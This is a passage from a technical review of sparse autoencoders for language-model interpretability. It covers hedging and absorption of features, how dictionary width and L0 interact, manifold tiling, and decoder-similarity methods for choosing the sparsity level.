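A stronger sparsity penalty prevents hedging only in some cases. It doesn't help with a parent and child feature, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the parent's latent can include some of the child without firing more often. It helped when two features were positively correlated but could each occur alone. A latent that mixes such features also fires when only the second one is present, and raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 penalized this extra firing enough to prevent the mixing. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent subtracted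 some of the second feature. This didn't make it fire more often, so the stronger penalty had no effect.

With a second latent, the autoencoder learned both correlated features exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. Since correlation alone did no harm, this control shows that having too few latents caused the mixing.

### Measuring hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding latents to dictionaries they had already trained. If an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should remove that part from the old one.

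They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens and then continued with two copies for another 250 million, adding 64 new latents to one copy. Write $\delta_i$ for the difference between the two copies in the decoder direction of old latent $i$. Their measure, the hedging degree, is

$$h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big),$$

where $m$ is the original width, $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps the part of the difference that lies in the space spanned by the new latents, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. The second term removes the overlap that chance alone would produce.

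On Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree fell as the dictionary grew wider. It was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, and was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. A very low L0 also seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders, but the effect was small compared with that of width.

In a single case at a width of 8,192, the researchers added one latent, and it came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent whose component in the new latent's direction shrank the most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links. Hedging predicts this because a stylesheet link is one of several kinds of link that use "rel".

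The trend with width is good evidence, but the values above zero in the widest dictionaries are harder to interpret. Trained latents tend to point in directions where activations vary a lot. Old latents probably drift mostly in those directions too, so they would overlap with new latents more than with random directions even without hedging. The value also depends on how many latents the researchers add, so it does not measure the share of latents that are mixtures.

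### Splitting and absorption in wider dictionaries

Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but makes its latents more specific. A latent for mathematics may split into separate latents for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such splitting in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. One dictionary had separate latents for words that begin with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" instead of a single latent for both.

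Splitting of this kind isn't necessarily an error. Anyone who wants to detect the letter can combine the two latents, and the distinction between them is useful for some purposes. Whether the wider dictionary is better depends on the level of detail required, and description length is one way to choose that level.

Absorption is more serious, because the general latent remains but becomes unreliable. The word "short" starts with S, so a correct dictionary would activate two latents on it, one for the word and one for the letter. An autoencoder can activate just one by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and leaving the letter latent inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, but the letter latent now has an exception that you couldn't predict from the other words it fires on.

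Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular features and four latents. One feature occurred on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder learned all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the rarer feature's latent represented the sum of the two features. This reduces the average number of active latents from 0.40 to 0.35 without reducing accuracy. It also lowers the L1 penalty on inputs with both features from 2 to about 1.41, the length of their sum.

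The dictionary in this experiment had as many latents as features, so absorption can occur even when a dictionary is not too large. It requires a parent and a child feature that both have latents, which becomes more common as a dictionary grows and gains latents for specific concepts. Setting L0 to its true value would not necessarily prevent absorption. If BatchTopK were trained on these four features with an L0 of 0.40, the correct dictionary and the absorbed one would both reconstruct every input perfectly, so the loss would not favour the correct one. At any lower L0, the loss would favour the absorbed one.

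### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real dictionaries using a concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of individual tokens and recorded its activations at those tokens. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to predict the letter from the activations. For each letter, they compared the probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

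In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents with an L0 of 59, the latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent normally did. It therefore contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the S latent normally would.

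The researchers also checked that the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The information that "short" begins with S was therefore passing through the latent for the word.

They next measured how often absorption occurred in all the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, up to layer 17 of the model. They counted a token as a case of absorption if the probe classified it correctly, every latent for the letter was inactive, and one other latent clearly supplied the letter instead. Absorption was more common in the wider dictionaries and at lower L0, but it occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 and TopK autoencoders they had trained themselves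 on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the letter's latent fires only weakly. But the researchers chose the cut-offs by inspecting examples, and the trend with width in Gemma Scope is based on only two widths.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but lowers precision. The letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no latent-based classifier matched the probe. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results varied from letter to letter. Narrowing the dictionary also reduces absorption, but it increases hedging.

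### Balancing the two problems

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption because each nested portion of the dictionary has to reconstruct the input by itself. The smallest portion has room only for general latents. If the latent for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short", the smallest portion has no "short" latent to make up for it, and its reconstruction gets worse. According to *HiPACE* (2026), Matryoshka designs performed best at moderate L0 in SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders trained on language models.

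However, a small portion is a narrow dictionary, so its latents hedge. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some so that the parent latent doesn't activate when the child feature is present. They therefore gave each portion's loss an adjustable weight, hoping that the two errors would cancel.

This worked in a toy model with one parent and three equally frequent children. With a weight of zero on the small portion, the children were absorbed, and with a very large weight, the parent's latent hedged. At 0.25, the learned latents were nearly perfect. But when the children occurred on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. At the best value, 0.17, the most frequent child was still slightly hedged and the rarest was slightly absorbed.

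On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used dictionaries of 32,768 latents with five nested portions and gave each portion about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These autoencoders did better than both ordinary and equally weighted Matryoshka autoencoders at sparse probing, and they split features less. However, larger weights on the small portions did better on one test of whether the latents separate two entangled concepts, and the researchers could not explain why. The weights are also another setting to choose, and the toy model suggests that the ideal choice differs between latents.

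### The best L0 depends on the width

A dictionary with too few latents can't represent every feature in an activation, so it should have fewer active latents than there are active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* by training autoencoders with only 25 latents on their 50-feature model. They reasoned that such a dictionary should learn the 25 most frequent features, since those contribute most to the reconstruction error. On average, 11 features are active on an input but only 7.6 of them are among those 25, so the target L0 falls to 7.6.

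They trained autoencoders with values of $k$ from 1 to 20. The latents were cleanest when L0 was near 7.6 and much more mixed when it was far above or below that. Even at 7.6, as hedging predicts, the latents included parts of the 25 rarer features, of which an average of 3.4 are active per input. At this width, the right L0 could limit this mixing but not prevent it.

The researchers conclude that narrower autoencoders should generally have a lower L0. If so, Gemma Scope 2's L0 targets cannot be right for every width, because it offers the same targets at widths from 16,000 to a million. But the rule comes from a dictionary with fewer latents than features, and it may not hold for larger dictionaries. Extra latents can represent combinations of features, as the latent for "short" does, so an input needs fewer active latents.

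Ranking features by frequency also assumes that they have similar strengths. A rare but strong feature can contribute more to the error than a common weak one, so on a language model the target would depend on both strength and frequency.

### The same problem with 16,384 features

Most of the evidence about width and L0 comes from models with at most a few dozen features. The SynthSAEBench model is more realistic, with 16,384 features. About two-thirds of these features belong to trees in which a child can occur only with its parent and siblings never occur together, so the model contains the conditions for both hedging and absorption.

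Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used only 4,096 latents because they expect any autoencoder trained on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. They think a good training method should recover features cleanly even when there are too few latents to represent them all, so they don't regard imperfect recovery as a flaw in the test.

None of the existing designs did, and changing L0 traded precision against recall, as it had for the first-letter latents. Linear probes detected the 4,096 most frequent features much better than the best latents did. The probes had the advantage of labels, but their success shows that the information was easy to read from the activations.

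For their further experiments, the researchers used an L0 of 25, which they say "seems to be a good setting for most SAEs". This is well below the true value of 34, as expected from the 25-latent experiment. But they chose it from their results rather than calculating a target for this width, so it only loosely supports the rule.

Increasing the width to the number of features does not guarantee recovery either, even when nearly all the latents are used. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, a Matching Pursuit autoencoder with 16,384 latents left only two unused but still recovered the features comparatively poorly.

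### Does a right width exist?

These experiments assume that the number of features is definite, even if unknown. Shi and colleagues treat the dictionary's width as separate from that number, and latents as only candidate features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) question whether adding latents always brings a dictionary closer to one latent per feature.

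In their model, an autoencoder with $N$ latents divides them among the features. Feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, which leave a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it occurs. Training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent represents each feature completely, and a second latent for the same feature adds nothing. The best use of $N$ latents is then to represent the $N$ most frequent features. Widening the dictionary adds the next features in order of frequency until none are left, so the right width is the number of features.

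Some features seem to be continuous. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that activations in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week lay along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. Moving an activation along a manifold, for example from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", changed the model's outputs smoothly.

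An autoencoder can represent such a curve by giving each short stretch its own latent, which is known as tiling. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points around a circle, and the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents. This improvement could continue up to dozens of latents for the circle and at least 10,000 for higher-dimensional spheres.

The danger is that latents spent on tiling a common feature are not available for rare ones. Suppose that feature frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that tiling goes on bringing small improvements for a long time. At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain, which gives

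$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that receive a latent grows in proportion to the dictionary width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide has latents for only about five times as many features.

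A single continuous feature could be enough to take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent. With a $\beta$ much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97 percent of its latents went to the manifold. One could then infer almost nothing about the number of features from the number of latents.

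### Whether real dictionaries tile manifolds

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, because the real values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on spheres with six to eight dimensions. To estimate $\alpha$, they measured how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Firing frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of 0.74 in one dictionary and 0.57 in the other, which they take to imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. In their formula, however, this exponent is $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these dictionaries on the harmless side. The estimate is weak in any case, because absorption and tiling also change how often latents fire.

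Their best evidence against runaway tiling comes from a more realistic version of the experiment. Features in real networks vary in intensity, so the researchers replaced the thin spheres with points at distances of 0.5 to 2 from the centre. The improvement then stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, with both L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders.

This may be because a latent with a threshold can pick out a narrow arc of a circle only at one intensity, meaning one distance from the origin. If it fires within 15 degrees of its direction at a distance of 1, it fires within 61 degrees at a distance of 2 and never at 0.5. TopK, which Michaud and colleagues did not test, might behave differently because it selects the latents with the largest values. If the latents have no offsets, doubling the intensity doubles all their values and leaves the selection unchanged.

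With TopK, the number of latents a circle needs would also depend on how many can fire at once. If two can fire, four latents reconstruct every point exactly. If only one can fire, and each latent reads and reconstructs along the same direction, four evenly spaced latents leave an average squared error of about 18 percent. Eight leave 5 percent, sixteen leave 1.3 percent, and no finite number eliminates the error. The right number of latents in that case depends on how much error is acceptable.

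Existing dictionaries show little sign of extreme tiling, in which many latents share one manifold. Such latents would have nearly parallel decoder directions, but few latents had a neighbour that close in the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Michaud and colleagues examined. In one of these dictionaries, with about 262,000 latents, they checked the latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, and all of those neighbours had stopped firing. A dictionary trained on an image model had many more close pairs, but these may have been duplicates rather than tiling.

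Bhalla and colleagues found a less extreme form of the problem. They argue that a small group of latents should ideally span the whole manifold and fire together at every point on it. In synthetic data, autoencoders came closest to this with about four active latents per input. Unrelated latents each covered a fragment of the manifold when fewer were active, and many redundant latents fired at each point when more were active. In autoencoders trained on language models, some latents covered narrow ranges of a concept and others overlapped.

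They also point out that several sets of latents can represent the same manifold equally well. For example, if eight latents tile a circle, rotating them all by a few degrees gives another eight that tile it just as accurately. Two training runs at the same width could therefore produce different dictionaries without either being wrong.

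## Can the right L0 be read off the trained decoder?

The true L0 of a language model can't be measured directly, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose inferring it from how closely the directions in the trained decoder resemble one another. A wrong L0 puts parts of the same feature into many latents, which makes their directions more alike. In synthetic data, the resemblance is smallest at the true L0. In language models, it rises steeply when L0 is too low, but it is a much weaker guide to whether L0 is too high.

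### Why mixing makes latents alike

Decoder similarity, written $c_{\text{dec}}$, is the mean absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. For a dictionary of $m$ latents with directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$, it is

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(w_i, w_j)\big|.$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

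Suppose that three latents represent the features $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, and that another feature, $g$, often occurs with all three. All four features are perpendicular. If the latents are correct, every cosine is 0 and so is $c_{\text{dec}}$. Now suppose that each latent takes in 0.3 of $g$. Its direction must still have length one, so the amount of its own feature falls to $\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2}$, or about 0.954:

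$$w_i = 0.954\,f_i + 0.3\,g.$$

The cosine of two different latents is then

$$w_i \cdot w_j = 0.954^2\,(f_i \cdot f_j) + 0.3^2\,(g \cdot g) = 0 + 0.09,$$

because the terms that pair $g$ with one of the other features are zero. Each of the three pairs has a cosine of 0.09, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0.09.

The absolute value matters because a low L0 can also make latents subtract a feature. If the third latent contains −0.3 of $g$, its cosine with each of the other two is −0.09. The average of the three cosines is then −0.03, which is closer to zero even though the latents are just as mixed. The average of their absolute values is still 0.09.

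Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove the general version. If latent $i$ contains an amount $\gamma_i$ of $g$, the cosine of latents $i$ and $j$ is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. Decoder similarity is therefore zero for the correct dictionary and positive if at least two latents contain some of $g$. The theorem assumes that $g$ has no latent of its own. If it had one, each of the three mixed latents would have a cosine of 0.3 with it, and the average cosine over all six pairs would rise to 0.195.

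The theorem shows that this kind of mixing raises $c_{\text{dec}}$. L0 doesn't appear in the theorem, so the claim that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest at the true L0 depends on experiments.

### The minimum in synthetic data

The researchers tested the measure on their synthetic model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders at L0 values from 2 to 25, with five random starts at each value. Decoder similarity was lowest at 11, the true value. The calculation uses only the trained decoder, so it doesn't require knowing the true features.

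The minimum was also in the right place when the feature directions overlapped, as they would in superposition. For dictionaries with 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were active on average. The measure therefore seems to give the best L0 for a given width, which is more useful than the true L0 if the dictionary is too narrow.

JumpReLU autoencoders gave a similar result. The researchers also expected L0 to change steadily with the sparsity coefficient, but it stayed near 11 over a wide range of coefficients. A likely reason is that the features in this model have similar strengths. Silencing any correct latent then adds a similar amount of error, while silencing a spurious one adds almost none, so every coefficient between those two amounts gives about the same L0. Features in a language model probably vary much more in strength, in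 which case there would be no such plateau.

### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each one on 500 million tokens, with three random starts for each L0. They compared the decoder measurements with sparse probing on more than 100 labelled tasks.

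In both models, the latents were very similar to one another at the lowest L0 settings, and the similarity fell quickly as L0 increased. The similarity curve then bent at an L0 of around 200, a point called the elbow. Sparse probing scores peaked at about the same L0.

The Llama curve had a clear minimum near the elbow and then rose, but the curve for layer 5 of Gemma had a long, nearly flat stretch above the elbow. In the first version of *Sparse but Wrong* (August 2025), which used a related measure, Gemma's lowest point was somewhere in that stretch rather than at the elbow. The paper therefore recommends using the elbow instead of the minimum.

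Choosing the elbow is sensible for a flat curve, but it weakens the method. The synthetic experiments supported choosing the minimum, which can be found by comparing numbers. An elbow has no exact definition, and two people could reasonably choose different values on a gentle bend. The researchers also appear to have settled on the elbow after seeing where the probing scores peaked, so the agreement between the two is partly built into the rule. Results on models not used to choose the rule would be better evidence.

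The elbow also applies only to the width at which it was measured. All these dictionaries had 32,768 latents, and the experiment with 25 latents suggests that a narrower dictionary would need a lower L0. Finding the elbow for another width, layer or model means training a new autoencoder for each L0. Calculating $c_{\text{dec}}$ takes little compute by comparison, because a single matrix multiplication gives the cosines for all of the about 537 million pairs of latents in a dictionary of this size.

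### JumpReLU at high L0

The researchers also trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens for each. At low L0, both types had latents that were very similar to one another, and both had poor probing scores. At high L0, BatchTopK's latents became more similar again and its probing scores fell. JumpReLU's latents changed much less, and its probing scores were much better than BatchTopK's.

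Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK has only one. As L0 increased, BatchTopK's threshold fell, as it must for more latents to fire. JumpReLU's average threshold rose slightly, and its thresholds varied more. We would expect this if JumpReLU were adjusting each latent's threshold separately to keep that latent from firing too often.

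JumpReLU's thresholds also receive gradients during training, so they can change together with the encoder and decoder, while BatchTopK's cutoff receives no gradient. The researchers found that BatchTopK relied more on its encoder biases, perhaps to compensate. These comparisons fit their explanation but don't isolate the cause, since the two designs also have different losses.

An L0 well above the elbow may therefore do little harm with JumpReLU but considerable harm with BatchTopK. A flat curve may mean either that the measure fails to detect the damage or that there is little damage to detect.

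### The earlier measure and its histograms

In the August 2025 version, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was an alternative measure, which the researchers introduced briefly in the main text and tested in an appendix. The main measure used projections, which show how strongly each decoder direction points along an activation. The projection of an activation $x$ on latent $i$ is

$$z_i = (x - b_{\text{dec}}) \cdot w_i.$$

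Most features are absent from any given input, so most correct latents should have projections near zero. A latent that contains parts of many features will have larger projections, because at least one of those features is often present. To turn this into a score, the researchers projected a batch of $b$ activations onto all latents, sorted the projections from largest to smallest, and took the value at position $n \times b$, which they called the $n$th decoder projection. On the synthetic model, this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both values of $n$ they plotted, 12 and 18.

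On language models, the shape of the curve depended on $n$. The elbow stayed in about the same place, but on layer 12 of Gemma, the JumpReLU curve had a clear minimum only when $n$ was 16,000. The researchers recommend setting $n$ to about half the number of latents. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation that a low score indicates a narrow spread of projections around zero. With 32,768 latents, position 16,000 is almost exactly the median. If the projections followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the value there would be only 3 percent of the standard deviation, so a change in the spread would barely affect it. The score must mostly reflect a shift in the distribution's centre or a change in its shape.

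The version presented at ICML in 2026 made $c_{\text{dec}}$ the main measure and added the theorem about shared features. $c_{\text{dec}}$ requires neither activation samples nor a choice of $n$, and its connection with mixing is easier to state. The change was not based on a finding that $c_{\text{dec}}$ locates the right L0 more accurately. The 2025 version said there was no strong reason to prefer either measure and recommended trying both.

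Decoder similarity ($c_{\text{dec}}$) and the projection score do not always agree. On layer 12, $c_{\text{dec}}$ reached its minimum at a slightly lower L0 for BatchTopK than for JumpReLU, while the projection score reached its minimum at roughly the same L0 for both, between 200 and 250. $c_{\text{dec}}$ matched the results of probing with a single latent more closely, and the projection score matched the results of probing with 16 latents. The researchers don't know whether this difference is meaningful.

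The distribution of projections can also show structure that their average hides. The researchers plotted histograms of all the projections for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12, at L0 values of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000. At 10 and 2,000, the projections formed a wide hump around zero, as they would if most latents contained parts of many features. At 200, the hump was much narrower. At 750, it was narrower still, and a second large hump began at a projection of about 10.

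Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that at an L0 of 750, some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. That L0 would then be too low for some latents and too high for others. This is plausible because latents need not all work best at the same overall L0. A latent needs a low threshold to detect a feature that is often weak, and a threshold that low might let another latent fire by mistake.

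However, the histograms are only indirect evidence for this, because they pool the projections of every latent on every input and so can't show whether the second hump comes from a particular group of latents. Some of the hump must come from latents that are firing, since a firing latent normally has a large projection. About 2.3 percent of the latents fire on an average input at an L0 of 750, and 0.6 percent at an L0 of 200. Separate histograms for each latent would show whether some latents get worse while others improve.

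### Public autoencoders

The researchers compared these values with the L0 of public autoencoders listed both on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, and in SAELens, a software library for training and loading autoencoders. They included every one for which SAELens gave an L0. Most had an L0 below 100, compared with the 200 to 250 that they consider correct for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They conclude that most autoencoders in use have too low an L0.

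That conclusion follows from their measurements for autoencoders of similar width on the layers they tested. It is an extrapolation for the rest of the survey, which includes different models and dictionary sizes, because the researchers had measured an elbow on only a few layers of two small language models, at one width. An L0 of 80 could be reasonable for a much narrower dictionary. But low values are so common that anyone using a public autoencoder has good reason to check whether a version with a higher L0 gives cleaner latents.

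### Searching for L0 during training

Training a separate autoencoder at each L0 takes a lot of compute, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the right value during a single run. Their procedure changes L0 slightly, checks whether decoder similarity has gone up or down, and uses the result to choose the next change.

Every 100 training steps, it measures the average decoder similarity over the last 10 steps. If $m_t$ is this average before a change of $\delta$ in L0 and $m_{t+1}$ is the average at the next check, the estimated slope is

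$$s = \frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{\delta}.$$

If the slope is positive, similarity rises with L0, so L0 should come down; if it is negative, L0 should go up. Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, then uses the slope estimates to adjust L0. The researchers limit the slope to between −1 and 1. They also set a minimum size for each change in L0, because noise would dominate the estimate if $\delta$ were too close to zero, and a maximum, because L0 could otherwise move too fast.

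The search has to start with L0 too high, because an autoencoder that has spent time at too low an L0 may not recover. It then has to cross the flat part of the curve, where the slope is close to zero and noise makes its sign unreliable. The researchers therefore add a bias meant to push L0 gently downwards. The bias is a tenth the size of the slope, so it can't reverse the slope's sign.

The printed formula for this, $s - 0.1|s|$, appears to have the wrong sign. Suppose noise produces slopes of 0.5 and −0.5 equally often. The formula turns them into 0.45 and −0.55, which average −0.05. An optimiser minimising similarity responds to a negative slope by raising L0, the opposite of what the researchers intend. Adding the bias instead of subtracting it would give 0.55 and −0.45, and L0 would drift downwards as they describe. This may just be a misprint, but anyone who implements the method from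 the formula should check which way L0 drifts.

The procedure worked very well on synthetic data, but on language models it needed so much tuning that the researchers consider its usefulness limited. The starting L0, the bias, the learning rate and the limits on each change all affected the result. The decoder also takes many steps to respond to a new L0, so the similarity measured after 100 steps partly reflects earlier changes. If the search keeps lowering L0 during this delay, it can pass the right value before the similarity begins to rise, and the damage may then be permanent. Because the method replaces one setting with several others, it saves work only if the same values suit many models, which nobody has shown.

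### How low is low?

A decoder similarity of zero is possible only if the dictionary has no more latents than the space has dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has activations of 2,304 dimensions, so a dictionary with 32,768 latents must contain many overlapping directions. Even random directions are nearly perpendicular in such a large space. The cosine of two of them has an average of zero and a variance of about $1/d$, which gives an expected absolute value of

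$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \times 2304}} \approx 0.017.$$

A dictionary of random directions, which has learned nothing about the model, would therefore have a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of about 0.017. Some useless dictionaries would score even lower. For example, a dictionary of every coordinate axis and its opposite merely copies the network's neurons. Each direction is perpendicular to all the others except its opposite, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is $1/(2d - 1)$, or about 0.0002. A low score on its own is no evidence that a dictionary is correct, so scores are informative only when we compare autoencoders that differ in L0 and little else.

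Random overlap also makes moderate mixing hard to detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge the overlap but expect the effect of mixing to be larger in most cases. The size of that effect depends on how much of a feature is shared and how many latents share it. If every latent contained 0.3 of the same feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise from 0.017 to about 0.09, which would be obvious. If only a tenth of the latents contained 0.3 of it, one pair in a hundred would have a raised cosine, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise by about 4 percent. If every latent contained 0.1 of the feature, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise by about 11 percent.

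The measure is therefore best at detecting a few frequent features that have spread through much of the dictionary, and it could easily miss damage to a small group of latents. In the first-letter experiments, for example, the latent for "short" had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S". If two latents had each absorbed that much of the direction, the cosine between them would rise by only about 0.014, which is less than the typical overlap between random directions.

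### When the true features are similar

The theorem assumes that the true features are perpendicular, so any similarity between latents comes from mixing. Related features in a language model may not be perpendicular. For example, the network might represent "France" and "Spain" with directions that share a component for countries. Correct latents for the two would then be similar, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ would count that similarity as mixing.

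In such cases, mixing can even lower the score. Suppose that two true features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, have a cosine of 0.2, so the correct latents do too. If the second latent's direction becomes $f_2 - 0.2f_1$, it is perpendicular to $f_1$. The pair's contribution to $c_{\text{dec}}$ falls to zero, although the second latent is now wrong.

The synthetic tests don't cover this possibility, because their features overlap only as they would in superposition, whether or not they are related. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger benchmark includes parent and child features, but it starts from random directions and then pushes them apart, so a child's direction is no closer to its parent's than to an unrelated feature's. The researchers say they did not try to model more complex geometry.

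This might not matter much in a sweep over L0. If the network's features resemble one another to a fixed degree, and the autoencoder learns that resemblance at every L0, the whole curve moves up and the elbow stays at the same L0. The problem would be serious only if the autoencoder learned the resemblance at some L0 values and removed it at others. Testing this would require synthetic features whose directions reflect how closely related the features are.

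Training can also make the decoder's directions less similar without changing L0. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a TopK autoencoder with an extra penalty on the overlap between decoder directions. A strong enough penalty will lower $c_{\text{dec}}$ at any $k$, so a low $c_{\text{dec}}$ no longer suggests that $k$ is right. It may not suggest that the latents are good either. *C²R* (2026) argues that OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder directions uniformly, can destroy latents for rare features early in training. Decoder similarity is therefore a more reliable guide for designs whose loss does not reward low similarity.

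### Does sparse probing confirm the elbow?

The main evidence that the elbow is in the right place on language models is that it agrees with sparse probing. This evidence is weaker because a dictionary can, to some extent, do well at probing without learning the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ones whose decoders keep their random starting directions during training. When a probe could use five latents, the versions with frozen components scored only 3 to 8 percent worse than the fully trained ones. A random decoder also has a $c_{\text{dec}}$ close to the random value at every L0. So good probing and low decoder similarity together don't show that a dictionary has found the network's features.

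Sparse probing scores are better evidence when only L0 varies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested sparse probing on 35 autoencoders trained on synthetic data, where the true directions are known. Autoencoders whose decoders matched those directions more closely generally had higher probing scores, so a sharp fall in scores at low L0 probably reflects worse latents.

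At high L0, the evidence is weaker. A sparse probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires too often may not lower the probing score. Chanin found that the match between decoder and true directions stayed high as L0 increased, but that on most designs the latents became worse detectors once L0 passed a certain point. Decoder similarity depends only on directions, so both measures can make a high L0 look acceptable even when latents fire too often.

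The decoder can also look right when a latent almost never fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a TopK autoencoder can learn a latent whose decoder direction closely matches a feature, but which is useless for detecting that feature because other latents nearly always take its place among the $k$ largest. Measuring the decoder alone cannot reveal this, because the encoder and the selection rule determine which latents fire.

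The best L0 for learning feature directions may differ from the best L0 for detecting features, even when the true features are known. In Chanin's synthetic tests, the scores for these two tasks did not always peak at the same L0.

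## Can the number of active latents be set for each input instead?

BatchTopK and JumpReLU already let the number of active latents vary from input to input, but the user still controls the average. Several newer methods calculate a count for each input, and most are presented as a way to avoid tuning the sparsity level. In most cases, though, the user or the designer still chooses another number that controls sparsity much as $k$ does.

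### Why one count does not suit every input

If the features in the five-feature experiment occurred independently, only about 35 percent of inputs would contain exactly two features, the true L0. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ would use too many latents on the roughly 34 percent of inputs with fewer than two features and too few on inputs with more than two. Omitting features in the second case leads latents to mix features. Giving each input as many latents as it has features would prevent these omissions.

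Real activations also seem to vary in how many latents they need. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) contrast a simple conjunction, which needs few latents, with specialised terminology, which needs many. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports two peaks in the distribution of latents per token. The lower peak comes from the marker that opens every text. Using fewer latents for this marker makes sense, but the autoencoder still used about 10 when one should be enough.

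A method can choose the right number of latents for an input and still keep the wrong ones. If an input contains four features and the weakest has a value of 1, a spurious latent with a value of 1.2 will displace the weakest feature's latent from the top four. JumpReLU can guard against this because each latent has its own threshold, but a method that only chooses how many of the largest latents to keep cannot.

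### Matching the norm of the activation

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, propose a rule called Approximate Feature Activation, or AFA. It infers the count from the norm of the activation, which is its length as a vector. If an activation $x$ is a sum of directions $w_i$ of length one with strengths $a_i$, then

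$$\|x\|^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

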